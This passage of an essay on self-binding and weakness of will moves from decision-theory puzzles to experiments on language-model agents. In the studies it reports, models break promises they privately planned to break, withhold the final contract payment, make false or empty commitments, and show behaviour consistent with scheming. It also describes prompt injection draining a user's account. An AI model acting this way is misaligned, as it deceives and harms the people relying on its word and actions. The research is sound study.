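| Case | A better plan | What the plan yields | What deciding step by step yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Pay on arrival | 900 | 0 |
| Toxin | Drink in the afternoon | 999,000 | 0 |
| Apple | Take ten pieces and stop | 0.999 | −9 |

Eve may foresee all her later choices, but if she is sure that her present choice doesn't influence them, she still does better to take the piece in front of her. Arntzenius and colleagues contrast her with a short-sighted man in Purgatory. God keeps offering him two future days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts every time, so he stays in Hell forever. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

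A plan that she can revoke doesn't help either. If she plans to stop after a million pieces, the next piece will still be worth taking when Satan offers it. Binding would save her, but only if it were extremely reliable. If she had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

A revocable plan can help an agent that is indifferent between its options. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he has no preference on any occasion and might say "0" forever. If he intends from the start to say "1" every time, and breaks ties in favour of his intentions, he wins without ever choosing an option he values less. Breaking ties this way cannot help Eve, because she is never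 indifferent.

### Why a bare decision seems to do nothing

A value-maximising agent compares its options afresh at every step, so an earlier decision can affect what it does later only by changing the options, their values or the rule for choosing among them.

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, tests the first possibility on a modern Ulysses, who passes a bar called the Sirens on his way home from work. He wants to go home to Penelope and dinner but expects to prefer the bar once his friends call out to him. The social theorist Jon Elster would advise him to do something besides deciding, such as taking another route. The philosopher Scott Shapiro holds that a genuine decision is enough, because it removes the option of going in. Verbeek replies that anyone could then cure weakness of will simply by deciding. Shapiro's account would also make it impossible to break a resolution,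 because if Ulysses did go into the bar, it would follow that he had never really decided to go home.

Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "being able to bind oneself". An agent may have extra *options*, each of which leads directly to the outcome of a whole plan, or extra *willpower*, so that it carries out whatever it plans. He argues that willpower cannot improve the results of an agent that follows standard decision theory. If its plan agrees with the theory, the agent would have acted that way anyway. If the plan conflicts with the theory, carrying it out would mean departing from the theory. The same is true of a value-maximising agent and its choice rule.

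A sophisticated agent accepts this and plans around its predicted behaviour. In the desert, it would give up as much as 900 for an enforceable contract to pay the driver. If nobody offered one, it would correctly predict that it would stay in the desert.

### Resolutions as reasons

A decision that removes no options might still change their values. In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun argues that resolving to do something creates an additional reason to do it, as promising does. She begins with Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who resolves to quit but finds the next day that the resolution doesn't restrain him. He now thinks he ought to gamble, so he isn't akratic. One lapse also hardly affects the benefits of being someone who sticks to plans, so it is hard to blame him for losing them. Sun thinks he is irrational because he ignores the reason his resolution gave him.

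Sun supports the comparison between resolutions and promises with two theories of promising. T. M. Scanlon thinks a promise binds because it gives someone an assurance about what the promiser will do. Someone who resolves to watch only one episode of a series gives herself a similar assurance, and can plan her evening around it. David Owens thinks promises serve people's interest in having authority over what others do, and Sun thinks resolutions serve a similar interest in having authority over oneself.

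In a value-maximising agent, such a reason would be a bonus added to the value of the resolved action. A bonus of more than 25 for waiting would keep the hyperbolic discounter to its plan at C, just as a fine of that size would. Parfit's traveller would pay if the bonus for paying were more than 100. Both agents would still choose the option with the highest value.

The main objection is that this allows *bootstrapping*. The philosopher John Broome finds it implausible that someone with no reason to do something could create one simply by deciding to do it. An agent that could set its own bonuses could make any action its best one. Sun answers that promises create reasons too, and nobody accuses them of bootstrapping. If Buridan's ass resolves to walk to the right-hand bale and the wind blows the bale away, the resolution lapses, just as a promise to meet a flight lapses when the airline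 cancels the flight. A resolution to do something immoral has the same force as an immoral promise, though philosophers dispute what force that is. A writer who resolves to watch television when she knows she should be working creates a reason, but a weak one, because the resolution doesn't represent her settled point of view.

On this last answer, a resolution's strength depends largely on the settled view behind it, so the act of resolving contributes less. The comparison with promises is also imperfect, because a promiser needs the other person to release her, whereas someone who has made a promise to herself can apparently release herself as soon as she is tempted. In an artificial agent, the bonus would work only if the agent couldn't cancel it at C, and whatever prevented it from cancelling would then be part of what bound it.

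Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, considers two other ways a resolution could affect an agent's values. A smoker may want to be resolute more than she wants the next cigarette, or she may believe, as with Ainslie's personal rules, that quitting for good depends on resisting that cigarette. The belief is hard to justify, since many people quit only after several failed attempts. Holton mainly objects that both accounts explain willpower as a stronger desire winning, whereas keeping a resolution feels like struggling against one. This objection has little force for an artificial agent, which could keep its resolutions without any feeling of effort.

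### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended a different selection rule, which allows a rational agent to carry out the plan it adopted even when another option now looks better. McClennen argued for *resolute choice* from its results. A resolute hyperbolic discounter gets the 150 without paying for the lock that a sophisticated one needs. In the desert, a resolute traveller gets 900, while a sophisticated one gets 900 minus the price of a contract, or nothing if no contract is available.

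In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier proposed that an agent should keep to a plan as long as carrying it out leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The traveller should therefore pay, since 900 is more than 0, and the woman in Kavka's puzzle should drink. The test rejects some plans. If someone threatens a costly lawsuit to frighten a rival and the rival isn't frightened, suing would leave the person who made the threat worse off than if she had never made it, so she shouldn't sue.

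But the test does not support resisting temptation if the agent applies it with the values it has at the time. At C, the hyperbolic discounter values waiting at 75. If it had never planned to wait, it would have taken the 100. By its present values, the plan makes it worse off, so under the test it should take the 100.

Critics object that Gauthier has shown only the benefit of being disposed to pay, since once the traveller is home, paying cannot affect whether the driver rescues him. They accept at most that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. A value-maximising agent in the desert would agree with them. If it could, it would rewrite its own choice rule so that it would pay, because this would raise its expected result from 0 to 900. But rewriting the rule would be an ordinary precommitment, since it would rule out a later refusal. A designer can therefore build in resolute choice,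 or an agent with the right tools can install it in itself, but a value-maximising agent cannot become resolute merely by deciding to.

### Plans and regret

Michael Bratman thinks that a plan can make it rational to resist temptation but not to drink the toxin. His example in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) is a diner who wants to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. She prefers a pattern of one glass to a pattern of two. Halfway through the meal, she briefly prefers to have a second glass just this once.

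One of Bratman's arguments is that her policy has a better claim than her preference for a second glass to represent where she stands, so following it can be rational. The preference concerns only this moment, while the policy organises her thought and action over many evenings. In his view, such continuity is part of what makes her one agent over time.

Bratman's other argument is that people with limited time and attention need stable plans. This need creates a presumption in favour of keeping a plan, even for someone who has stopped to reconsider it. A present preference normally overrides the presumption, and keeping the plan anyway would be what he calls "policy worship". But the diner also knows that she would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. Bratman thinks this knowledge can prevent her present preference from overriding the presumption.

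A test based on regret divides the cases in the opposite way from Gauthier's. The diner would regret giving in, but the woman with the million dollars would have no reason to regret not drinking the toxin. An account based on regret therefore explains resistance to temptation, but not why the traveller should pay.

A standard value-maximising agent has no regret, because its values count only rewards still to come. A designer could add a penalty for regret. If taking the 100 at C brought a penalty of 60 the next day, the agent would discount the penalty to 30, value the 100 at only 70 and wait for the 150. This penalty would change the agent's values. The designer could instead change the selection rule, so that the agent disregards any preference it expects to regret acting on.

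Verbeek argues that a plan has authority because the agent distrusts its later judgement. His Ulysses has reason to decide in advance because he doubts that he will weigh the bar against dinner correctly once his friends are calling. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that older boys don't. Mark expects his values to change but has no reason to expect his later judgement to be mistaken, so he shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life. By this standard, a gym agent that expects to misjudge exercise has grounds for a resolution. The hyperbolic discounter's grounds are less clear, because at C it predicts both rewards correctly and differs from its earlier self only in how it weighs a delay.

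### Keeping the question closed

Holton's account distinguishes *reconsidering* a resolution from *revising* it. A resolution gives a person a reason not to reconsider when prompted by the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Once she reconsiders, the resolution is only one consideration among many and may not settle the matter.

Holton answers the bootstrapping objection, which is that a resolution seems to create a reason out of nothing. He imagines a young, healthy smoker who ought to quit soon, though quitting today is no better than quitting next week. She should refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to quit today, but needn't if she has resolved to quit next week. Holton replies that her resolution gives her a reason only against reconsidering the matter. He compares her to people ruled by a god who punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for them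 to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not irrational to avoid doing long division.

On this account, the toxin puzzle gives reasons both for and against reconsidering. The money has already arrived, which is a good reason to reconsider, but the resolution was meant to defeat the wish to avoid a day's illness, which is a reason not to. Holton thinks that anyone who does reconsider should refuse to drink. He also thinks that not reconsidering has to be a habit, because someone who asks herself whether to reconsider has already begun to do so. Nobody has a habit suited to a unique offer from a billionaire, but exchanges in which one person must act first, such as the hitchhiker's, are common. People can develop a habit of doing their part in them without further thought, and others can learn to recognise that habit.

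Holton cites experiments in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a puzzle. He takes these experiments as evidence that willpower is a separate faculty that tires like a muscle, but admits they don't show that willpower works by preventing reconsideration. The evidence has since weakened. Hagger and colleagues repeated a related experiment in 23 laboratories in 2016 and found almost no effect.

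An engineer could build an agent that compares its options once, then carries out the chosen plan without comparing them again until some listed event occurs, such as an injury. This is possible whether or not people work the same way. While following the plan, the agent would not be maximising value, since it wouldn't know which option had the highest value. Its resolution would need little enforcement, because it would discover that it could gain by breaking the plan only if it compared its options again. But anything else that restarted the comparison would also end the resolution.

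### Choosing a whole policy

Another way to get these results is to maximise over something larger than an action. Let V(π) be the total reward the agent expects if it follows policy π from the start, including the effects of other people's responses to that policy. There are then two rules the agent could use:

- Step by step: in each state s, take the action a with the highest Q(s,a).
- By policy: find the π with the highest V(π), and in each state s take the action π(s).

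In an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with exponential discounting, the two rules lead to equally good results. In the desert case, they lead to different choices. Once the traveller is home, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, so an agent that decides step by step refuses. But the policy of paying is worth 900 and the policy of refusing is worth 0, so an agent that maximises by policy pays.

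Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent asks which policy looked best before it made any observations, then does what that policy prescribes in its situation. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a function that other people may also have worked out. The driver predicts what the traveller will do by working out, in effect, the output of the traveller's decision function. If that output were "refuse", the driver would have foreseen it and left him behind, so the function should output "pay". An agent of either kind would also drink the toxin if the scanner detects only intentions the agent will carry out.

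Such an agent does not take its highest-valued option in the sense used so far, because at home it pays even though it estimates that refusing would bring more reward from then on. One could redefine the value of an action as the value of the best policy that includes it. Paying would then have a value of 900 and refusing a value of 0, so the agent would again take the higher-valued option, but these values would no longer be the reward it can expect from that point on.

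This answers the objection that the agent will compare its options again. A resolute agent must follow its plan even when its present comparison favours another option, whereas an agent that chooses the best overall policy can repeat its comparison as often as it likes and get the same answer. Meacham describes a similar theory, *cohesive decision theory*, in which the agent scores each complete strategy by the probabilities and utilities it had at the beginning, then does what the best strategy prescribes now. He notes that this requires no willpower or earlier commitment.

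The choice of utilities matters when an agent's preferences change. The first version uses the agent's original utilities, but Meacham also offers one that uses its present utilities. If utilities include how the agent discounts delay, a hyperbolic discounter that started six days earlier waits at C under the first version, because the 150 was better by its original values, and takes the 100 under the second. So maximising by policy prevents preference reversals only if the agent also keeps its earlier values, and an agent like Mark might have good reason to abandon them.

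The approach can also require an agent to give up a benefit it can see. In a version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in the first of two transparent boxes only if she expects the agent to take that box alone. The second always holds a thousand. An agent that maximises over policies leaves the thousand dollars behind even when it can see that both boxes are full. Some people object that an agent should act on what it now knows, but Meacham answers that the policy already takes this knowledge into account, because it specifies what to do in each situation the agent might face.

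Maximising by policy does not make an agent honest either. If the driver rescued everybody, the best policy would be to refuse to pay. If she judged travellers correctly with probability q, paying would have an expected value of 900q and refusing 1,000(1 − q), so paying would be the better policy only if she were right more than about 53% of the time.

### What value-based learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what ordinary learning methods do when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In its example of self-driving cars, careful driving reduces accidents on any particular day, but other drivers may cut off a type of car more often once they learn that it is always careful.

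They simplify Newcomb's problem by hiding the contents of the first box and using smaller payoffs. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Taking both boxes is always worth 5 more, yet the policy's value rises from 5 to 10 as p goes from 0 to 1.

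Bell and colleagues considered value-based learners that come to choose their highest-valued action almost all the time. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its values become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes has the highest value given that the learner follows that policy. If another action were better, the learner would eventually value it more highly and switch. The only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, so the learner cannot settle on the policy worth 10. For the same reason, a learner that repeatedly met Parfit's driver should learn to refuse to pay, and the driver would rescue it less and less often.

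A learner may also never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he predicts the agent will be. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that takes its highest-valued action except for occasional exploration never does this, so it keeps changing its policy.

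The result is weaker for learners that stop exploring. Only the actions such an agent keeps taking need to have equal values, and a policy that always takes the same action meets this condition automatically. An agent could therefore keep taking one box, which is the better policy, only because it never learned that taking both would yield more. It could abandon that policy after trying both boxes a few times.

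Bell and colleagues suggest learning the values of policies instead of actions, and cite earlier work in which learners that did this found the best policy they considered. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It describes a working agent for Newcomb-like problems with a single state, which avoid the difficulty of searching through policies for long tasks.

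### Whether inability to bind is an excuse

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that step-by-step maximising ruins Eve, but deny that she is irrational. In their view, an agent makes decisions one at a time, and if each is rational, decision theory gives no grounds for criticising the sequence. They imagine replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about Eve's interests. Each adviser should recommend taking his piece, because he cannot affect what the others do. Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, which is not a failure of reasoning.

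Meacham draws a general claim from this, the *Binding Principle*: if a decision theory gives bad results only for agents that cannot bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. The principle has an awkward consequence for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are *causal* decision theorists and judge an act by what it brings about. *Evidential* decision theorists judge an act by what it indicates, so they take one box in the standard Newcomb's problem and usually end up richer. Causal theorists reply that evidential theorists also lose money in some cases, such as the one with transparent boxes. But an evidential theorist who could bind herself before seeing the boxes would bind herself to take one, so under the principle her loss doesn't count against her theory. Causal theorists can't use this defence when the predictor made her prediction before they were born, because they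 would still take both boxes even if they could bind themselves, since binding could not affect the prediction.

Meacham rejects the principle. A problem in which Eve can bind herself has more options and is therefore a different problem, so doing well in it does not excuse a theory's advice in the original one. He does accept the weaker claim that a bad result is no objection to a theory if *no* theory could avoid it without binding. But cohesive decision theory avoids Eve's bad result without binding. Taking the first n pieces and stopping is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which rises with n but never reaches 1, so there is no best strategy, and the theory allows Eve to choose any sufficiently large n. It permits her to stop but does not require it, whereas resolute choice requires her to stop if she has planned to.

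The disagreement is about whether rationality applies to single choices or to whole strategies. The example of the advisers supports the first view only if their decisions are independent. If they all reason in the same way, functional decision theory treats their decisions as a single output, and "take" is then disastrous. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that an adviser's choice still has no causal influence on the others, however similar they are. An agent's designer doesn't have to settle this, because she chooses the agent's decision rule as well as its options. If she leaves the agent unable to bind itself, she can still give it a rule under which it doesn't need to.

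## Judgement and action in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by generating text, and its designer does not write its decision rule directly. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A separate program then extracts an action from the text. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, for example, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had their models end each answer with "ACTION=" and the name of a button. If no valid name appeared, the program pressed a button at random.

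A language-model agent has a policy, but it usually doesn't compute a value for each option. Always choosing the most probable token wouldn't make it a value-maximising agent, because that token may not lead to the most reward.

Training on reward doesn't necessarily make it one either. The usual way of training a model on human preferences maximises

expected reward − β × divergence from the original model,

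where the divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best policy by this standard gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is the original model's probability for the answer and r(y) is its reward. Suppose the original model gives one answer 90% of the time, with a reward of 1, and another 10% of the time, with a reward of 2. With β at 1, even a perfectly trained model would give the worse answer 77% of the time. It would be like the Boltzmann-rational agent, but with a bias towards what the original model would have said.

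The proof that a value-maximising agent cannot be akratic therefore doesn't cover language models. Whether they are ever akratic is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what we count as a model's judgement.

### What could count as a judgement

A model's judgement might be the verdict it gives when asked, the plan or calculation it writes before acting, or an internal state that researchers read from the network's activity. Its action is its final answer, a move in a game or a tool call.

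A model's stated verdict is also an action, produced by the same policy as its other actions. A model that recommends abstaining in one context and orders wine in another may only have learned different responses to different prompts. For an agent to be weak-willed, its better judgement must also last until it acts and have some influence on its actions.

When a model's action departs from its stated verdict, there are several explanations besides weakness of will:

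- The stated verdict never guided the model's actions.
- The prompt changed the model's judgement before it acted.
- The model made a promise that it didn't intend to keep.
- The model was unable to do what it said it would.

### The Akrasia Benchmark

The Akrasia Benchmark, which Yang introduced in *The Seeds of Scheming* (2025), tests whether a model sticks to a correct answer. It has 132 questions about such things as capital cities, multiplication and common misconceptions. The model answers each question under four conditions:

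- *Baseline*: the plain question.
- *Synonym*: the same question in different words.
- *Temporal*: the question again after about 250 tokens of filler.
- *Temptation*: the question with some pressure towards a wrong answer. This can be a remark that many people say the capital of France is London, a multiple-choice list with a decoy, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?"

A model makes an "akratic slip" if it answers a question correctly at baseline but incorrectly in another condition. Yang left out questions that the model got wrong at baseline. The table gives the percentage of the remaining questions that the model still answered correctly, with ranges where the result varied with the sampling method.

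| Model | Synonym | Temporal | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100 | 98–100 | 96–97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 99 | 83–88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 99 | 94–96 |

Rewording and filler made almost no difference, so the errors under temptation are not just random variation. Yang also compared models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at resisting claims about what many people say, but slightly worse with negated questions. He called the measure "way too simplistic" and acknowledged that the questions were too easy.

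Tests of whether a model acts against its own judgement should leave out questions it couldn't answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sorted cases where a model gave way to a user by whether it could produce the right answer. A Llama model lacked the answer and deferred to the user in 41–42% of trials, and abandoned a correct answer in 23–32%, so it lacked the answer in more than half of the cases where it gave way.

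Yang's test does less to rule out the possibility that the model changed its mind. What many people say is evidence, though weak evidence about capital cities, so a model that answers "London" may have come to accept that answer. The benchmark doesn't measure what the model believes while it is under pressure. It also tests beliefs about facts, not judgements about what to do. Finally, Yang describes the slips as involuntary, whereas akrasia is intentional.

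A better test would leave the tempting remark in place and ask the model which answer is true and which is best to give. If it replied "Paris" to both questions and then told the user "London", it would be acting against a judgement it still held. If it thought "Paris" was true but agreeing with the user was best, telling the user "London" would be insincere rather than weak-willed.

Yang also asked 11 models whether scheming is the best course of action, all things considered, and all of them said no. Four had been part of an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests, and Yang takes the contrast as a strong indication of akrasia. But the models gave a general opinion about scheming, not a judgement about a particular option in a particular situation. A model could sincerely reject scheming without recognising that it is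 scheming.

### A correct calculation and the wrong button

Schmied and colleagues measured a "knowing-doing gap" within a single response. Their task was a *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between buttons that give random rewards with different averages. To do well, the agent must balance pressing the button with the best average so far against trying others.

A standard solution, the upper confidence bound or UCB algorithm, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a common version, the score of a button that the agent has pressed n times out of t presses in all is

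average reward + √(2 ln t / n).

After 20 presses, a button with an average of 0.5 from 10 presses scores 1.27, while one with an average of 0.2 from two presses scores 1.93. The algorithm presses the second button because the agent has less data on it. A button the agent has never pressed takes priority over both.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.) The two choices differ only when the top-scoring button is one the agent has never pressed. So in the greedy cases, the model pressed a button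 it had already tried after calculating that it should try a new one.

This looks more like akrasia than a slip on Yang's benchmark does, because the calculation comes just before the action and the model learns nothing new in between. But the researchers told the model which algorithm to use, so it could have calculated what the algorithm recommends without judging that following it was best. The calculation would then be a judgement only in Hare's "inverted commas" sense. The model may also have been bad at turning a list of scores into a choice, which would be a lack of ability.

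Researchers could test a model for weakness of will by editing the scores it calculates for each button before it chooses one. If its choice never changed, the calculation would have no influence on its actions, so ignoring it wouldn't be weakness of will. If the choice sometimes followed the edited scores, the researchers could ask the model which button it thought best and see whether it still pressed a different one. They could check whether it can identify the highest score by giving it the finished scores and asking only for the highest.

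The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, had a problem that looks more like habit. When one action appeared many times in the record of earlier presses, the model chose it up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The figure for the 27B model was 14%. Schmied and colleagues attribute this repetition to the first stage of training, in which models learn to imitate text. It therefore does not depend on values learned from reward, unlike the habitual controller discussed earlier.

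Schmied and colleagues further trained the 2B and 9B models on their own written reasoning, rewarding what led to good results in the game. The 2B model then tried 12% more of the buttons. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers concluded that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but these results measure exploration and lost reward in the smaller models, not how often an action matched a correct calculation. The models may have learned to explore more without acting on their own conclusions more often. Schmied and colleagues expected the findings to hold for larger models but did not test any.

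### Promises in games

Other researchers have tested whether models keep promises. In one of their games, the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 worth of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 worth and costs $2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 in enjoyment and pays $1.20 more, so she is $3.80 better off. The other four pay $4.80 more between them.

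In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in this and five other one-shot games. The prompt gave the model its own public announcement, the other players' announcements, and the goal of maximising its payout. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of those that would harm it.

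There is little sign of weakness of will here. The researchers assigned the promises to give every model the same choices, so the models had no resolutions of their own to abandon. They also had instructions to maximise their payouts and faced no penalty for breaking a promise. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes free, non-binding messages like these as *cheap talk*. An agent that takes the highest-paying option in each game would break the same promises.

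Shi and colleagues also had another model rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for how much awareness it showed that a promise was being broken. For most of the models tested, most ratings were low. An agent that gives no thought to its promise probably has not judged that it should keep it, although the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the choice.

In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then acted. This design can distinguish an agent that never meant to keep its promise from one that planned to keep it but later did not.

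The results depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in the diner's dilemma but 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%. Where agents broke their word most often, they had already planned more than 90% of the breaches privately. This is insincerity rather than weakness of will, because the agents did what they had planned to do. The insincerity wasn't always selfish. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word 98.4% of the time in the diner's dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left all five agents better off.

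GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteer's dilemma, where everybody loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. In 27.9% of all cases, it planned and announced one action and then took another. These cases are the study's best candidates for weakness of will, but a simpler explanation is that an agent that has announced it will volunteer gains a good reason to hold back when it sees that somebody else will. The breaches also became more common over the first few rounds, as agents learned who tended to volunteer.

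To rule out a reasonable change of mind, researchers could fix the other players' announcements in advance and show them to the agent before it makes its plan. If the agent later departed from the plan, it could not be responding to new information about the other players. The plan might still be misleading because, as Shi and colleagues note, it is text the model produced and may not reflect the process that determines its actions.

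### Contracts broken at the last payment

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied longer commitments in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In their main scenario, a customer and a caterer carry out a contract over 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles. The models also negotiated contracts with each other, but to test separately how they carried contracts out, the researchers used 180 contracts they had generated. In these tests, the other party was a program that kept its side of the contract until the model broke it.

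The models were the first to break the contract in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, when it played the customer. It met its obligations on 83% of turns, but typically withheld the final payment once it had all the food. Its average final utility was 366, compared with 344 for a customer that complied as long as the caterer did. Parfit's traveller would also withhold payment once he was home, but the driver could foresee this, whereas the caterer had already delivered.

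Sajja and colleagues ruled out the most obvious form of inability, that the contracts were too hard to satisfy. They varied the probability that a compliant agent could satisfy the contract from 55% to 95%, and the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 93.6% of breaches by customers and 55.6% of breaches by suppliers were deliberate. For example, Claude Opus 5, as a supplier, made its deliveries until the remaining payments would no longer cover its costs, then decided that losing those payments was cheaper than fulfilling the contract.

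An agent that concludes a breach is best and then commits one is acting on its judgement. The other 44% or so of supplier breaches could include mistakes as well as weakness of will. Sajja and colleagues describe the models as failing to follow through resolutely, in McClennen and Gauthier's sense. This description is fair, but it doesn't establish weakness of will in Holton's sense, because there is no evidence that the models had resolved to pay.

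The prompt also made a large difference. The researchers originally told the models to maximise utility. When they told them not to break the contract first, or gave them incentives such as repeated dealings, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models generally earned less as a result. *Cooperate to Compete* suggests that models are especially sensitive to prompts in competitive games because they are trained to be helpful assistants but have to play as competitors. Changing the prompt may therefore change which option a model judges best without affecting its ability to act on that judgement.

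Breaches despite an explicit prohibition would be more promising evidence of weakness, but the prohibition reflects the developer's judgement, which the model might not share. Some breaches may also be unavoidable. The researchers' own compliant program broke 2.8% of its contracts as a supplier, presumably because random stock losses sometimes made delivery impossible.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

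Sometimes a language-model agent has no way to do what it promises. A chatbot that offers to remind a user tomorrow may not run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an *empty commitment* as a promise to act later that nothing in the agent's tools or set-up can carry out. They gave models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Each model had either no tools, basic tools that couldn't act later, or basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff.

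The researchers counted three kinds of failure: empty commitments, false claims that something had been done, and promises the agent could have kept but took no step to carry out. With no tools and no information about their set-up, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more capable model, failed in 4.4%, mainly because it declined requests or asked questions instead of promising. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own. When the researchers checked its ratings of the open-weight models against 400 human labels, they found that it tended to overcount failures.

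An empty commitment cannot be akratic, because the agent could not have kept it. The agent has not abandoned a resolution either, because it stores nothing that could guide its behaviour the next day. When the researchers told the open-weight models when they would run and what they would remember, failures fell by nearly half in cases where the agent couldn't do what the user asked, so many of the false promises were due to ignorance.

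This information made no difference where a scheduler was available. All five models sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool that would create it. Nothing seems to tempt the agent to skip the call, so this is more like forgetting than weakness of will. The agent may not have learned that a promise requires a tool call. An explicit rule to call the tool or decline removed most failures across the benchmark, which supports this explanation, but it also made the models refuse more requests that they could have carried out. Having a separate checker flag bad replies for rewriting removed more failures and caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

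### Telling the explanations apart

A contract's final payment would be a good setting for a more decisive experiment. The researchers would ask the agent at the start of the contract what it intends to do about that payment, and ask again just before the payment which option it judges best, all things considered. Nothing relevant would change in between. Suppose the agent then withholds the payment:

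| Intention at the start | Judgement before paying | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Withhold | The promise was insincere |
| Pay | Withhold | The agent changed its mind |
| Pay | Pay | The agent acted against its judgement |

In the second case, the agent would be weak-willed in Holton's sense if it had resolved to pay *because* it expected to be tempted, and had no good reason to reconsider. In the third case, it would be akratic only if its stated judgement was sincere, it was able to pay, and it withheld the money intentionally. The researchers could check whether it was able to pay by having it make an identical payment when it had nothing to gain by withholding the money.

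Asking an agent for its judgement could change what it does next. With a language model, researchers can avoid this by copying the whole context just before the decision, then asking one copy for its judgement and letting the other act. They would have to repeat this many times because the policy is random. If the first copy judged that it should pay in 70% of runs and the second paid in 70%, they would disagree in 42% of pairs by chance alone. A systematic difference, such as 95% for judgement and 70% for action, would be harder to explain as noise.

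The stated judgement might still be unconnected to what the agent does. To test this, researchers could vary the agent's incentives and its reasons separately. Increasing the amount the agent could keep should make it withhold the payment more often without changing its judgement. Giving it a stronger reason to pay, such as greater harm to the caterer if it doesn't, should strengthen its judgement and make it pay more often. If the stronger reason changed only what the agent said, its stated judgement probably never guided its actions.

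## What self-binding designs for AI agents require

Even if an AI agent never acts against its own judgement, its designer may want it to constrain its later choices. Such a constraint could reduce the danger of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, for instance to make it drain its user's bank account (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*). An assistant with permission to make payments could give up that permission before reading unfamiliar web pages, so that planted instructions can't make it pay anyone.

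A design like this has four requirements:

1. The agent has a reason to expect that its later choices will be worse by its present values.
2. It has a forecast of those choices that is good enough to show what a constraint is worth.
3. It has a means of constraint that the later agent cannot cheaply undo.
4. There is a rule for legitimate release, which settles who may lift the constraint and when.

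### The reason and the forecast

An agent with fixed values and correct beliefs, acting alone, usually has nothing to gain by removing its own options. AI agents often don't meet these conditions. Someone can manipulate them through their inputs, and their developers may retrain them to pursue something else. They can lose track of what they are doing during a long task. They may also make a particular kind of mistake at a rate their developers have measured.

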